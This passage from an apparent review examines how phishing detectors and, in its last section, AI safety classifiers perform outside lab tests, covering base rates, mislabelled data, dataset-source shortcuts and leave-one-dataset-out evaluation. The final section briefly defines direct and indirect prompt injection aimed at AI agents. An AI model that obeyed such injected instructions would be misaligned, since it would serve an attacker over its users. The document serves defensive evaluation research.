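Dalton and colleagues conclude that unrealistically high base rates largely explain the strong results in the phishing literature. High base rates could plausibly explain high precision, F1 and average precision, but not high recall or a low FPR. The low-rate benchmarks can't show whether recall and FPR would worsen in real use, because they reuse the pages of the 24% benchmark.

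### Error pages labelled as phishing

A crawler that arrives late or encounters cloaking may save a takedown notice, a server error or a harmless site instead of the phishing page. Unless someone checks the saved page, it enters the dataset as an example of phishing.

Dalton and colleagues looked for such pages in two public datasets, Crawling2024 and one by Aljofey and colleagues. A program first removed pages that had no code or had titles such as "404 Not Found". A person then spent about an hour on each dataset, inspecting one page from each of the largest groups of similar pages and applying the same verdict to pages very similar to it.

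| | Aljofey and colleagues | Crawling2024 | PhreshPhish |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Phishing" pages before the audit | 27,280 | 26,687 | 250,002 |
| Removed: no code | 1,843 | 1,427 | 0 |
| Removed: title of an error page or similar | 12,715 | 6,322 | 0 |
| Removed after human inspection | 3,324 | 3,945 | 2,418 |
| Share of "phishing" pages removed | 65.5% | 43.8% | 1.0% |
| Share of harmless pages removed | 35.6% | 14.6% | 0.2% |

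The totals exclude duplicate addresses. The audit counted these separately and found 2,936 among the phishing samples of Aljofey and colleagues and 1,069 in Crawling2024. PhreshPhish's low figure is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because its creators had already cleaned it with the same procedure.

They also estimated that about 3,200 phishing pages would remain in the first dataset and 8,400 in the second if the inspection continued to the end. These estimates may be too low because the inspector started with the largest groups. Error pages tend to form large groups because they look alike, so the uninspected pages probably contain a smaller share of them.

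Error pages can raise a detector's test score if they are more common among the samples labeled as phishing than among the harmless ones. In Crawling2024, 23.7% of the phishing samples have a title that the audit rejected, compared with 2.3% of the harmless samples. A rule that flagged only pages with such titles would have a precision of 90% on the original dataset, but in a browser it would catch almost no working phishing pages. A trained classifier can learn this rule along with genuine signs of phishing, and both would raise its test score.

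Near-copies of training pages in the test set also raise scores. Suppose they make up 40% of the test set's phishing pages. If the detector recognises all of these and 80% of the rest, its measured recall is 88%, although it catches only 80% of pages it has not seen before. A random split makes such overlap likely because it scatters the pages of one phishing kit across the training and test sets. Dalton and colleagues report that when public datasets came with a ready-made split, the split was random.

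Wrong labels can also lower a good detector's score. When a cloaked site redirects the crawler to the real bank, the bank's own page is stored in the dataset as phishing. A detector that correctly classifies that page as legitimate is then scored as having missed an attack. If a tenth of the phishing samples were like this, a perfect detector would have a measured recall of 90%. The audit therefore shows that scores on these datasets are unreliable, but not that every published score is too high.

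### Learning the source instead of the attack

Researchers usually collect phishing and harmless samples from different sources, so a classifier may learn to recognise the source rather than the phishing, even if every label is correct.

PhreshPhish may have this problem too. At least half of its phishing addresses have nothing after the domain name except a slash, while three quarters of its harmless addresses have 17 or more characters there. Some of this difference may be real, since many phishers use free hosting services that give each site its own subdomain, and some may come from the way feeds record attacks. To protect users' privacy, Dalton and colleagues also removed the query, the part of an address after a question mark, and they applied their privacy measures only to harmless pages. If the phishing addresses kept their queries, a question mark alone would identify a page as phishing.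 They acknowledge that the phishing pages their crawler saved may also be easier to detect than those it missed.

Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *The Fragility of Phishing Detection Models*, studied this problem in six public collections of emails. They used logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, two simple classifiers that weigh the words in each message. They first trained the classifiers to identify which collection a message came from. Logistic regression was right 97.2% of the time and the support vector machine 98.1%.

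The contents of the collections make the result less surprising. One consists of messages from around 2000 on topics that interest linguists, and another of email from the energy company Enron. Two others, Nazario and Nigerian Fraud, contain only fraudulent messages. A classifier can therefore label messages from those two correctly by recognising which collection they came from, even if it has learned nothing about fraud.

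A phishing classifier may not rely on the source even when the source can be identified. Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan looked for direct evidence by listing the most influential words and hiding suspicious ones. They found that the classifiers relied partly on dates, email headers and markers specific to a collection.

They also tested classifiers on collections left out of training. Classifiers trained on a single collection gave unstable results on the others. Training on five and testing on the sixth worked better, with F1 between 0.82 and 0.90 for logistic regression and between 0.76 and 0.89 for the support vector machine. F1 depends on the share of phishing in a collection, which differs across the six, so some of this variation may not reflect differences in how well the classifiers work. Both classifiers are much simpler than GTE, and more capable models may rely less on individual words.

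### Training at the wrong base rate

Bhuiyan and Bhuiyan also varied the share of phishing in the training data, which Dalton and colleagues had kept fixed. Classifiers trained with a lot of phishing kept high recall in use as long as the threshold stayed the same, but their recall fell sharply when the operator could handle only a limited number of alerts. When attacks became common, classifiers trained with little phishing gave mostly correct warnings, but they missed many more attacks, and their scores were less reliable as probabilities.

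A logistic regression score estimates the probability that a message is phishing, and that estimate includes the base rate in the training data. Suppose the wording of a message is ten times as common in phishing as in harmless mail. A model trained on an even split should give it odds of 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. A model trained with one phishing message for every 99 harmless ones should give it odds of 10 to 99, or about 9%. With a threshold of 50%, only the first model flags the message.

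The two models could still rank all messages in the same order, in which case a new threshold would make their decisions identical. The limit on alerts is harder to deal with. A classifier with 95% recall and a 3% false positive rate flags about 3.5% of all mail when 0.5% of mail is phishing. If the security team can check only 1%, the operator has to raise the threshold, which removes correct warnings along with false alarms. An even training split is harmless only if the classifier still has enough recall at a threshold that keeps alerts within the number the team can check.

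*An In-Depth Benchmarking and Evaluation of Phishing Detection Research for Security Needs* (El Aassal, Baki and colleagues, 2020) introduced PhishBench, a system for comparing phishing detectors under identical conditions. One experiment kept the total at 36,457 web addresses and varied the ratio of phishing to harmless addresses from 1:1 to 1:10 in both training and testing. F1 fell for every classifier. A naive Bayes model dropped from 89% to 47%, while bagging, which combines many decision trees, lost only 5.9 percentage points. Boosting, another way of combining trees, started level with bagging but lost 15.3 points.

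These falls reflect changes in training as well as the arithmetic effect of the class ratio on F1. At 1:10, the classifiers had only about 3,300 phishing examples to learn from, instead of 18,200. Retraining at the new ratio can also make a classifier less likely to label something as phishing, which limits the loss of precision. Bagging had an F1 of about 97.6% on balanced data and lost 5.9 points at 1:10. Without retraining, it would have lost about 9.5 points if its errors were spread equally over the two classes.

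*A Comprehensive Reexamination of Phishing Research from the Security Perspective* (Das, Baki and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment with a similar pattern. As the ratio of malicious to harmless pages went from 1:2 to 1:20, precision fell only from 97.6% to 94.2%, but recall fell from 96.6% to 81.6%. With a fixed classifier and threshold, only precision would have fallen.

All these ratios are still far from those in real use. At 1:10, phishing makes up 9% of the sample, almost 200 times the lowest base rate in PhreshPhish.

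### When PhishBench used new data

PhishBench also retested nine published detectors after retraining them on newer data. Of the eight with a published score for comparison, five did worse on balanced data, two did better and one did the same. Most of the differences were small, but one website detector fell from 99.2% to 69.3%, which El Aassal and colleagues attributed to its type of classifier. Changing the ratio of phishing to legitimate examples usually affected scores more. Whittaker and colleagues' detector, rebuilt without two features that depended on Google's private data, scored 95.9% on balanced data and 71.9% at 1:10. One email detector improved as phishing became rarer, from 90.2% to 96.5%.

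More worryingly, classifiers did much worse on newer addresses when they did not get new training data. El Aassal and colleagues collected addresses in July 2019 and ran their three best classifiers on the usable ones, 718 phishing and 887 harmless. All three had scored above 97% on the original data, but they scored 57%, 75% and 80% on the new addresses.

Phishing made up 45% of the new set, close to the even split of the original test, so the base rate can't explain the drop. The classifiers were missing more attacks, raising more false alarms or both, and F1 doesn't show which. El Aassal and colleagues attribute the result to evolving attacks, but the harmless addresses were new as well, so false alarms on them could also have lowered the scores. Adding some of the new addresses to the training data raised two of the scores, to 70% and 82%, but lowered the third from 75% to 63%.

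The email results looked far better, but they may be misleading. With the headers included, the best classifiers still had an F1 of about 99.5% at 1:10. But one of the most useful features was the string "zzzzason", which the creators of the SpamAssassin email collection had used to hide usernames. Other influential words included "sony" and "hackingteam", two companies whose emails were in the data. If such markers separate the classes almost perfectly, changing the ratio will hardly affect the score, so an experiment that varies only the ratio will not reveal them.

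El Aassal and colleagues also tested four classifiers on 197 phishing emails that their university's filter had missed between 2013 and 2018. The classifiers caught between 96.4% and 98.5% of them, which suggests that they had learned more than the quirks of their training data. But the test included no harmless mail from the same university, so a classifier that flagged every email with an unfamiliar header would have done as well.

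### How common these faults are

Das and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on detecting phishing addresses and 67 on detecting phishing websites, mostly published between 2010 and 2017. Most of the address papers and more than 60% of the website papers tested only on balanced data. The reviewers counted a dataset as balanced if its numbers of phishing and harmless samples were of the same order of magnitude, so some of these datasets could have had several harmless samples for each phishing one, which is still far fewer than in real traffic.

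The review also found that about 55% of the address papers did not state when their data were collected, and only 25 of the website papers gave dates. Without dates, a reader cannot tell whether a detector was tested on attacks newer than its training data. Only two website papers used a measure designed for unbalanced classes, and only one of those had unbalanced data.

Das and colleagues also found that the harmless samples often gave classifiers a shortcut. Many researchers took these samples from Alexa's list of popular sites, which contained only domain names, while phishing feeds supplied full addresses, so a classifier could separate the two by length alone. PhreshPhish has the reverse pattern, with short phishing addresses and long harmless ones, so a classifier that learned to rely on length from one dataset could fail badly on the other. Crawling outwards from the popular sites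 gives full addresses but can produce too many pages from a few large sites. Before Das and colleagues limited the number of addresses from each domain, 50 domains supplied 75% of the addresses in their crawl.

A newer review suggests that some habits have improved. Alam and colleagues rated 55 detectors, most of them published since 2019, with a scheme they call PHILTER. Language models extracted evidence from each paper and proposed ratings, which two experts then checked and corrected. These are the results for the three criteria closest to the faults described above:

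| Criterion | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of harmless pages in the test | 3 | 11 | 41 |
| Adaptation to changing attacks | 9 | 19 | 27 |
| Reporting suited to unbalanced classes | 17 | 37 | 1 |

A paper had to test on both little-known sites and pages that legitimately show another company's brand, such as a shop with a PayPal button, to get a high rating on harmless pages. Three quarters of the papers got a low rating because they tested only on popular or reputable sites, so their published false-positive rates may understate the rate in ordinary browsing. The problem is worst among the 35 detectors that learn directly from features of the page or address, of which 29 have a low rating and none has a high one.

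A paper received a high rating for handling changing attacks only if it had both a design that could cope with them and a test on data from a later period than the training data. Nearly half of the papers had neither. Nine papers, several of them recent, received high ratings, which shows that such tests are feasible.

Reporting has improved the most, with five of the six papers from 2025 receiving a high rating. But this criterion covers only which measures a paper reports, so a paper that reports precision, recall, F1 and the area under the ROC curve could receive the top rating even if it tested on an unrealistically even split of phishing and legitimate examples. Readers could at least use those measures to calculate the precision to expect at a lower base rate, which they could not do from accuracy alone.

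Alam and colleagues chose the 55 papers with a preference for well-regarded journals and conferences, and among the feature-based detectors they mostly kept highly cited papers. The sample is therefore not random, and less prominent work may well have weaker tests.

The ratings also describe the published tests, which can be a poor guide to how well a detector works. The classifier by Whittaker and colleagues received a low rating for the variety of harmless pages in its test, although Google used it to maintain a blocklist for the whole web.

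## Phishing detectors on fresh attacks and live traffic

Several research teams have run published phishing detectors on newly reported attacks or on live streams of web pages. Most detectors did worse than in their original tests, though the classifier behind Google's blocklist did only slightly worse. The size of the drop depends heavily on which phishing and harmless pages the team collected.

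### Seven detectors on reported phishing pages

Ji and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, on the 451,514 phishing pages they had collected from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's feed. They tested seven detectors that judge a page by its appearance. Phishpedia checks a page for logos from a list of known brands and flags it if the domain doesn't belong to the brand shown. PhishIntention, introduced in *Inferring Phishing Intention via Webpage Appearance and Dynamics* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2022), also requires the page to ask for credentials, such as a password, or lead to a page that does. DynaPhish extends both systems by searching Google for brands missing from the list. Involution is a general image-recognition model that can also compare logos. PhishZoo, from 2011, searches the screenshot for known logos with an older image-matching method, and VisualPhishNet and EMD compare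 whole screenshots.

Ji and colleagues gave the detectors the same list of 277 brands, retraining them where necessary, so that differences between brand lists would not decide the outcome. The basic list contained 3,064 logos, and an extended list added 103, mostly slight variants of those already included. Of the phishing pages, 312,355 imitate 110 of the listed brands, and the other 139,159 imitate brands not on the list.

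The table gives recall with the extended list. The last column is the false-positive rate (FPR) on the 2,500 harmless snapshots of popular sites.

| Detector | Recall in an earlier lab test | Recall, listed brands | Recall, all brands | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishpedia | 87.1% | 88.0% | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| PhishIntention | 90.6% | 66.2% | 52.7% | 0% |
| Involution | none for phishing | 84.8% | 66.7% | 4.0% |
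| PhishZoo | 84.8% | 86.4% | 86.3% | 93.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | 55.0% | 40.6% | 41.3% | 13.5% |
| EMD | 54.8% | 31.3% | 30.3% | 26.4% |
| DynaPhish | no comparable figure | not tested | 22.0% | 0% |

DynaPhish's searches were slow and expensive, so Ji and colleagues tested it on only 4,190 pages, with the basic list. The lab figures for Phishpedia and PhishIntention come from the papers that introduced them. Those for PhishZoo, VisualPhishNet and EMD come from tests by Liu and colleagues, and the designers' own figures may differ. Even the lab scores are uncertain, since Lin and colleagues had earlier measured 76.2% recall for EMD with different thresholds and reference screenshots.

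Ji and colleagues' conclusion that all seven detectors did worse than originally reported is too strong for Phishpedia, which matched its original recall for brands on its reference list after its logos were updated. PhishZoo's recall also held up, but only because it flags nearly everything, including 94% of the harmless pages. When it caught a page imitating a listed brand, it named the right brand only a third of the time.

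### Unknown brands and changed logos

Phishpedia caught 31% of the pages that imitated unlisted brands and PhishIntention caught 22%, based on subtracting the results for listed brands from those for all brands. Both detectors compare logos with a list, so they probably caught these pages by accident, either because they wrongly matched the logo to a listed one or because the page also displayed a listed brand's logo. A wrong match on a harmless page causes a false alarm. Only 14 of the 100 popular sites belonged to listed brands, and Ji and colleagues attribute many of Phishpedia's false alarms to its wrongly matching other companies' logos to listed ones.

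Logos on the list can also go out of date. When a company redesigns its logo, attackers copy the new version, which may not resemble the stored one closely enough for a detector to match them. Adding 103 logos raised Phishpedia's recall on listed brands from 74.5% to 88.0%, catching about 42,000 more phishing pages. Recall rose by 3.5 percentage points for Involution and by only 0.6 for PhishIntention.

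Ji and colleagues inspected 1,000 missed pages for each of six detectors to find out why they failed on brands they covered. In 194 of Phishpedia's misses, the page used a version of the logo that was not on Phishpedia's reference list. In another 264, the logo looked to the reviewers like a listed one. Phishpedia usually located these logos correctly but gave them a similarity score below its threshold of 0.83. Of the 206 such cases that had passed its other checks, 190 scored between 0.6 and 0.83. A lower threshold would catch some of them but raise an already high false positive rate. In most of the remaining misses, the logo was altered, hidden or removed. Ji and colleagues suspect deliberate evasion in some of the near misses, although careless copying could have the same effect.

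PhishIntention failed for a different reason. In 377 of its 1,000 misses, it found a logo that resembled a listed one, but 349 of these pages did not meet another condition for being flagged, such as asking for credentials. The original test could not reveal this weakness because Liu and colleagues measured recall only on phishing pages that asked for credentials directly, which made up 86% of the phishing pages in their collection. In the smaller sample by Ji and colleagues, 2,155 of the 4,190 pages had no such request, so some of PhishIntention's lost recall comes from this limitation of its design.

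The new test may also have put PhishIntention at a slight disadvantage. When a page has no password field, the system can click likely links and check where they lead. This requires a working site, and most of the reported sites would have disappeared by the time of the test. In a live trial by Liu and colleagues, 138 of PhishIntention's 1,942 correct detections, about 7%, depended on clicking.

### How sampling changes the gap

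Lin and colleagues chose the 181 brands on Phishpedia's original list because they were the ones imitated most often in their own phishing collection. The list covered 99.1% of that collection, which they also used to measure recall, so missing brands could hardly lower the measured recall. In the newer test, 31% of the phishing pages imitated unlisted brands.

That 31% may exaggerate how common unlisted brands are. Ji and colleagues grouped about 2.2 million usable pages into 4,190 clusters of similar screenshots and kept at most 1,000 pages from each, because a fifth of the clusters held four fifths of the pages. This cap prevents a few campaigns from dominating the results, but it mostly removes pages from the largest campaigns, which probably imitate famous brands that are more likely to be on the list.

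With the basic list, all six detectors tested on both sets had lower recall on the sample of 4,190 pages, one from each cluster, than on the full set. Phishpedia's recall, for example, was 57.2% on the sample and 61.0% on the full set. Giving large clusters less weight lowered recall, so restoring their full weight would probably raise it.

The weighted average from the discussion of easy and hard items makes this concrete. If k is the share of phishing pages that imitate listed brands, Phishpedia's recall with the extended list is about

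recall = 0.88 · k + 0.31 · (1 − k)

Assuming recall within each group stays the same, overall recall is 70% when 69% of attacks imitate listed brands, as in the test. It would be about 82% if the share were 90%, and about 87%, the same as in the original paper, if the share were 99%. This suggests that most of the measured gap for Phishpedia comes from how often attackers choose a brand outside the list.

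The fresh-feed test could also overstate recall. The crawler could open only 39% of the addresses in the feed, and the pages it missed may be harder to detect, as may attacks that nobody reported. Recall in actual use could therefore be higher or lower than in this test.

### Live streams of new domains

Phishpedia raised 1,820 alerts during its 30-day trial on CertStream in September and October 2020. Lin and colleagues judged 1,704 of them to be real phishing, a precision of 93.6%. In the lab, where half the pages were phishing, precision had been 98.2%.

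The fall in precision is surprisingly small. The lab results imply an FPR of about 1.6%. If one page in 500 on the stream was phishing, the highest rate plausible given Lin and colleagues' sample, that FPR would have reduced precision to about 10%. Phishpedia's FPR must therefore have been far lower on the stream. EMD, which also works from screenshots, flagged 299,082 pages during the trial. If Phishpedia screened at least that many, its 116 false alarms mean an FPR of no more than about 0.04%. The FPR was probably lower on the stream because a typical new domain displays no famous logo, while the popular sites in the lab test often did.

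Two detectors that learn from labelled examples, URLNet and StackModel, did far worse than Phishpedia in the same trial. URLNet uses only the page's address, while StackModel also uses the page's code. Lin and colleagues trained both on their lab collection, which took its phishing pages from a commercial feed and its harmless pages from a list of popular sites. On the stream, URLNet flagged 422,093 pages and StackModel 327,894. The researchers checked each detector's 1,000 most confident alerts and found 13 real phishing pages for URLNet, 9 for StackModel and 939 for Phishpedia.

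In a smaller test, StackModel and URLNet caught nearly every attack but raised too many false alarms. Lin and colleagues used a simple rule-based tool to pick 1,500 pages with suspicious addresses, of which 16 were phishing. StackModel caught all 16, URLNet 15 and Phishpedia 14. But StackModel's precision was only 1.3%, so it must have flagged about 1,230 of the 1,500 pages, including 82% of the harmless ones. URLNet's figures were almost the same, while Phishpedia flagged only two harmless pages.

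The low base rate cannot explain an FPR of 82%. StackModel had learned that phishing pages tend to have short code that seldom mentions their own domain name. This rule worked well for separating reported attacks from popular sites, but many ordinary new sites have the same features. The model had again learned the source of the pages instead of the attack, and this time the errors showed up on a live stream. The comparison was somewhat harsher than ordinary use would be, because the 1,500 addresses were chosen for looking suspicious, which is especially hard on URLNet, and because Lin and colleagues had rebuilt the competing systems themselves.

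Liu and colleagues ran a second trial on CertStream for two months from April 2021. PhishIntention raised 2,081 alerts, of which 1,942 were correct, a precision of 93.3%. Phishpedia found slightly more phishing pages, 2,071, but raised 1,033 false alarms. Its precision was 66.7%, compared with 93.6% the previous autumn.

The two trials do not show why Phishpedia's precision fell. The brand list had grown from 181 brands to 277, which gave Phishpedia more logos to confuse with harmless ones. The mix of sites in the stream could also have changed, or phishing could have become rarer there. Whatever the cause, an operator who had relied on the first trial would have underestimated the number of false alarms.

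Phishpedia and PhishIntention together found 2,200 real phishing pages on the stream, of which Phishpedia caught 94% and PhishIntention 88%. Their true recall is unknown but must have been lower, because both look for logos of the same brands and will miss many of the same attacks.

### One detector, many false-positive rates

Together, the trials and lab tests show how much results depend on the choice of harmless pages. The rates in this table for the original lab test and the live streams are calculated from the published counts and precision figures. The limits for 2021 assume that at least 614,245 pages were screened, because VisualPhishNet flagged that many in that trial.

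| Harmless pages | Phishpedia's FPR | PhishIntention's FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Popular sites in the original lab tests | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| New domains on CertStream, 2020 | at most 0.04% | not tested |
| New domains on CertStream, 2021 | at most 0.17% | at most 0.02% |
| 2,500 snapshots of 100 popular sites | 16.2% | 0% |
| Login or main pages of 110 listed brands | 7.3% | 2.7% |
| 3,049 new sites that display a large company's logo | 45.5% | 5.1% |

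For the last group, Liu and colleagues deliberately collected harmless sites that show another company's logo for a legitimate reason, such as a Facebook sign-in button or an advertisement. Phishpedia flagged nearly half of them. An attacker could spread links to such sites until users stopped trusting the warnings. The same weakness caused far fewer false alarms across all the new domains, where such sites are a small minority.

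The 16.2% false-alarm rate that Ji and colleagues measured for Phishpedia is less precise than a sample of 2,500 pages would suggest. They took 25 monthly snapshots of each site, and a site that looks much the same every month will produce the same verdict every month. Sixteen sites flagged in every snapshot would account for 400 of the 406 false alarms.

PhishIntention's perfect score has the same limitation. The 95% confidence interval for its FPR would extend to about 0.15% if the 2,500 snapshots were independent, but to about 3.7% if they amounted to only 100 independent observations. PhishIntention did flag three of the 110 brands' own pages, because its list of legitimate domains was incomplete. For example, the list included two of Santander's domains but lacked a third.

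### Chrome's in-browser detector

Every detector so far in this section came from researchers, and companies may use better ones. Pourmohamad and colleagues studied one of the most widely installed, the detector inside Google Chrome, which then had about three billion users. They tested versions of it from 2019 to 2023 on real phishing sites from PhishTank, the volunteer feed. It detected only 14% of them. It gave some phishing pages low scores and often failed to classify a page at all.

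The detector's design explains part of the difficulty. It runs on the user's device, so it has to be small and fast, and it must work on any page the user opens. For much of the period it relied on the page's address and code. By 2022 Google had added the model that examines the page's appearance, which improved detection, but many phishing sites still got through. The detector did especially badly on sites without a login form.

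Pourmohamad and colleagues also set up their own phishing sites, in groups of 35, to see whether a detection in Chrome would lead Google to add the site to its blocklist. In May 2020 and January 2021, detection made little difference, and sites reached the blocklist mainly after someone reported them. The researchers told Google in February 2021. The Chrome team agreed with the findings and said it was working on improvements. In another experiment in April 2023, Google blocked 10% of the sites that did not use cloaking within an hour and 51% within seven days. Sites that used cloaking remained largely unblocked.

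These results show weak protection, but they do not measure a gap between the lab and the field, because the same model has no published lab score. Google may have known that the detector would miss most attacks and accepted this to avoid false alarms. A strict threshold could explain much of the low recall, as in the earlier example with two bell curves, but the 14% figure is not enough to tell a strict threshold from a poor model.

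The measurements also end in April 2023. Google has since changed Chrome's protection, including by adding the in-browser checks for tech support scams that Bawa and colleagues described in 2025, so the 14% rate may no longer be current.

### Google's blocklist classifier

The classifier that Whittaker and colleagues built for Google is the main counterexample to the idea that phishing detectors perform much worse outside the lab. It began updating Google's blocklist automatically in November 2008. Each day, users reported about a thousand suspicious addresses and Gmail's spam filters supplied about five million more. The classifier examined each page's address, content and hosting, and Google retrained it daily on the previous three months of data.

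The evaluation used pages from the same stream. The training set covered 16 April to 14 July 2009 and contained 9.4 million pages, of which 1.1% were phishing. Whittaker and colleagues divided it by date into five parts of nearly three weeks each. They trained a model on four parts and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every part. Phishing attacks seldom lasted more than a few days, so dividing the data by date kept most attacks from appearing in both training and test data. They then trained a model on the full period and tested it on 1.5 million pages from the first two weeks of August, of which 1.1% were again phishing.

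| | Cross-validation, April to July | Later test, August |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing pages caught | 98,467 | 15,585 |
| Phishing pages missed | 5,217 | 1,382 |
| Harmless pages flagged | 2,479 | 166 |
| Harmless pages passed | 9,282,232 | 1,498,943 |
| Recall | 95.0% | 91.9% |
| Precision | 97.5% | 99.0% |
| FPR | 0.027% | 0.011% |

The share of phishing pages missed rose from 5.0% to 8.1%, but precision improved. Whittaker and colleagues attribute both changes to better labels. They took the first period's labels from the blocklist only a day after the period ended, but waited ten days before taking the August labels, which gave Google more time to discover phishing pages it had missed. The corrections turned some false alarms into correct detections and added some misses.

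A change in the mix of attacks could also have contributed. About 51,000 of the 103,684 phishing pages in the first period came from one campaign that imitated Bank of America with identical pages. If the classifier caught all of these, its recall on the other attacks was about 90%. A smaller share of such easy pages in August would have lowered overall recall.

The August test was also stricter than normal operation in one respect. The model was two and a half to four and a half weeks old when it was tested on the new pages, whereas Google normally replaced it every day.

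### Why Google's gap was small

Google tested its classifier on the pages it would have to judge in use, at nearly the same base rate of phishing. This removed the most obvious reasons for test results to differ from live performance. But the pages were heavily filtered before they reached the classifier, so the good results apply only to the pages that remained.

Between April and July 2009, the system received 446 million addresses. It discarded 227 million because they were invalid or belonged to one of 2,778 well-known safe sites. It skipped another 203 million to avoid sending too many requests to the same sites, and errors removed 3.6 million more. The classifier received complete data for 13.2 million pages, or 3%. Whittaker and colleagues then limited each domain to 150 pages a week in their dataset. A phishing page that the system skipped before classification does not count as a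 miss in the published recall.

Filtering also made the precision target easier to reach, because most of the addresses came from spam and the list of safe sites removed many harmless pages in advance. If the classifier had instead screened ordinary browsing in which one page in 10,000 was phishing, with the same recall and FPR as in August, its precision would have been about 45% instead of 99%. Google protected ordinary browsing by applying the classifier to a narrower stream and giving browsers the resulting blocklist. It also required a manual review for the riskiest decisions, which were those to block popular pages.

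The labels are the evaluation's main weakness. They came from Google's blocklist, which the classifier itself helped to fill, and people reviewed less than 1% of the system's input. If the classifier missed a phishing page and nobody reported it, the evaluation counted the page as harmless. Harmless pages are so numerous that even a low rate of such errors can greatly change the recall figure. If 0.1% of the pages that passed as harmless in August were really phishing, recall was about 84% instead of 91.9%.

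Whittaker and colleagues cite an independent study in which the blocklist contained 97% of the phishing pages examined within two hours of the start of an attack, which is some evidence that it was fairly complete. That study used a much smaller sample of known attacks, so there could still be a group of pages that both the classifier and the public overlooked. The labelling problem also affects recall much more than precision, because the owner or visitors of a wrongly blocked site may complain, while a phishing page that nobody recognises stays mislabelled.

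The result is old, and phishing has changed since 2009. The classifier could classify only what its crawler retrieved, and the 2023 experiment with Chrome suggests that cloaking now keeps many phishing pages off the blocklist. Still, Google's experience shows that developers can avoid a large gap by testing on their own stream, separating the data by date and retraining often.

The table below compares the results. "Before" means the earlier lab test or cross-validation. The figures from Ji and colleagues use the extended list.

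| Study | Kind of test | Measure | Before and after | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues: Phishpedia | Fresh feed | Recall | 87.1% to 88.0% for listed brands, 70.5% for all brands | Brands missing from the list |
| Ji and colleagues: PhishIntention | Fresh feed | Recall | 90.6% to 66.2% for listed brands, 52.7% for all brands | More pages without a request for credentials; missing brands |
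| Ji and colleagues: VisualPhishNet and EMD | Fresh feed | Recall, all brands | 55.0% to 41.3%; 54.8% to 30.3% | Greater variety of page designs |
| Ji and colleagues: Phishpedia | Snapshots of 100 popular sites | FPR | 1.6% to 16.2% | Confusion with listed logos, repeated across snapshots of the same sites |
| Lin and colleagues: Phishpedia | Live stream, 2020 | Precision | 98.2% to 93.6% | Rarer phishing, largely offset by easier harmless pages |
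| Liu and colleagues: Phishpedia | Live stream, 2021 | Precision | 99.5% to 66.7% | Rarer phishing; possibly more mistaken matches from a longer brand list |
| Liu and colleagues: PhishIntention | Live stream, 2021 | Precision | 99.8% to 93.3% | Rarer phishing, largely offset by easier harmless pages |
| Lin and colleagues: URLNet and StackModel | Live stream, 2020 | Precision of the top 1,000 alerts | 1.3% and 0.9%, with no matching lab figure | Features of the training sources mistaken for signs of phishing |
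| Pourmohamad and colleagues: Chrome | Fresh feed, 2019 to 2023 | Recall | 14%, with no lab figure | Unclear: limits of the design, pages left unclassified, perhaps a strict threshold |
| Whittaker and colleagues: Google's blocklist classifier | Later pages from its own filtered stream | Recall and precision | Recall 95.0% to 91.9%; precision 97.5% to 99.0% | More complete labels; possibly a different mix of attacks |

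## Controlled tests of AI safety classifiers on unfamiliar data

Researchers have tested AI safety classifiers on datasets left out of training, on newly written attacks, and after an update to the model a probe reads. Published drops in performance range from about one percentage point to more than fifty. Many classifiers get worse, but some of the drops mostly reflect a different mix of harmful and harmless prompts.

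### What the common benchmarks contain

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares guard models on the public datasets WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. Hu's *Safety-Flag* (July 2026), a newer benchmark, takes about 200 items from each of seven older benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items | Share harmful | Origin of the harmless items |
|---|---|---|---|
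| WildGuardTest (2024) | 1,699 with usable labels | not reported | Partly synthetic, partly written by people |
| ToxicChat (2023) | 5,083 | about 7% | Real prompts to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna |
| XSTest (2023) | 450 | 44% | 250 prompts written by hand to sound dangerous |
| Safety-Flag (2026) | about 1,400 | about 50% | Samples from seven earlier benchmarks, including XSTest |

ToxicChat comes closest to real traffic, because people typed its prompts for their own purposes and most are harmless. But visitors to a chatbot demo in 2023 probably asked for different things than today's users of a coding agent (covariate shift). Its labels also cover toxicity and jailbreaking rather than misuse, such as seeking help with a cyberattack. Its base rate of 7% is still far above the negligible share of harmful prompts that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assumed in real traffic.

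XSTest has a much larger share of hard-to-classify harmless prompts than ordinary traffic, so a classifier's false-positive rate (FPR) on it will usually be too high to use in the precision formula. XSTest is also so small that a classifier with no false alarms on its 250 safe prompts could still have an FPR of about 1.5% on prompts of this kind. A less visible risk with WildGuardTest is that a classifier could learn the style of synthetic prompts as well as their content.

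Hu split Safety-Flag evenly between harmful and harmless items because a benchmark with only harmful items rewards a model that flags everything. Precision measured on this even split would not carry over to real traffic. The seven sources also define harm differently. In one, the task is to judge whether a described action is immoral, which few guard models were built to do. Hu found that guard models raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose language models, but several missed more harmful items outside the categories they were designed to cover.

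Averaging scores over such different sets can be misleading. Artificial Analysis ranks models by their mean F1 on the first three benchmarks, but F1 depends on the base rate. A classifier with 90% recall and a 5% FPR on both XSTest and ToxicChat would have an F1 of 0.92 on the first and 0.70 on the second.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Phishing detectors can learn to recognise the source of a page instead of the attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested whether classifiers of malicious prompts have the same weakness.

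Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. The malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions meant to override the ones the AI system should follow. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides them in an email, web page or other text that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could label prompts from those eleven correctly just by recognising the dataset.

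The main classifier was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta. Fomin first tested it with ordinary cross-validation, shuffling all the prompts into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until each part had been tested. Every dataset therefore contributed to both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained the probe on 16 datasets and tested it on the 17th, repeating this until each dataset had been left out once.

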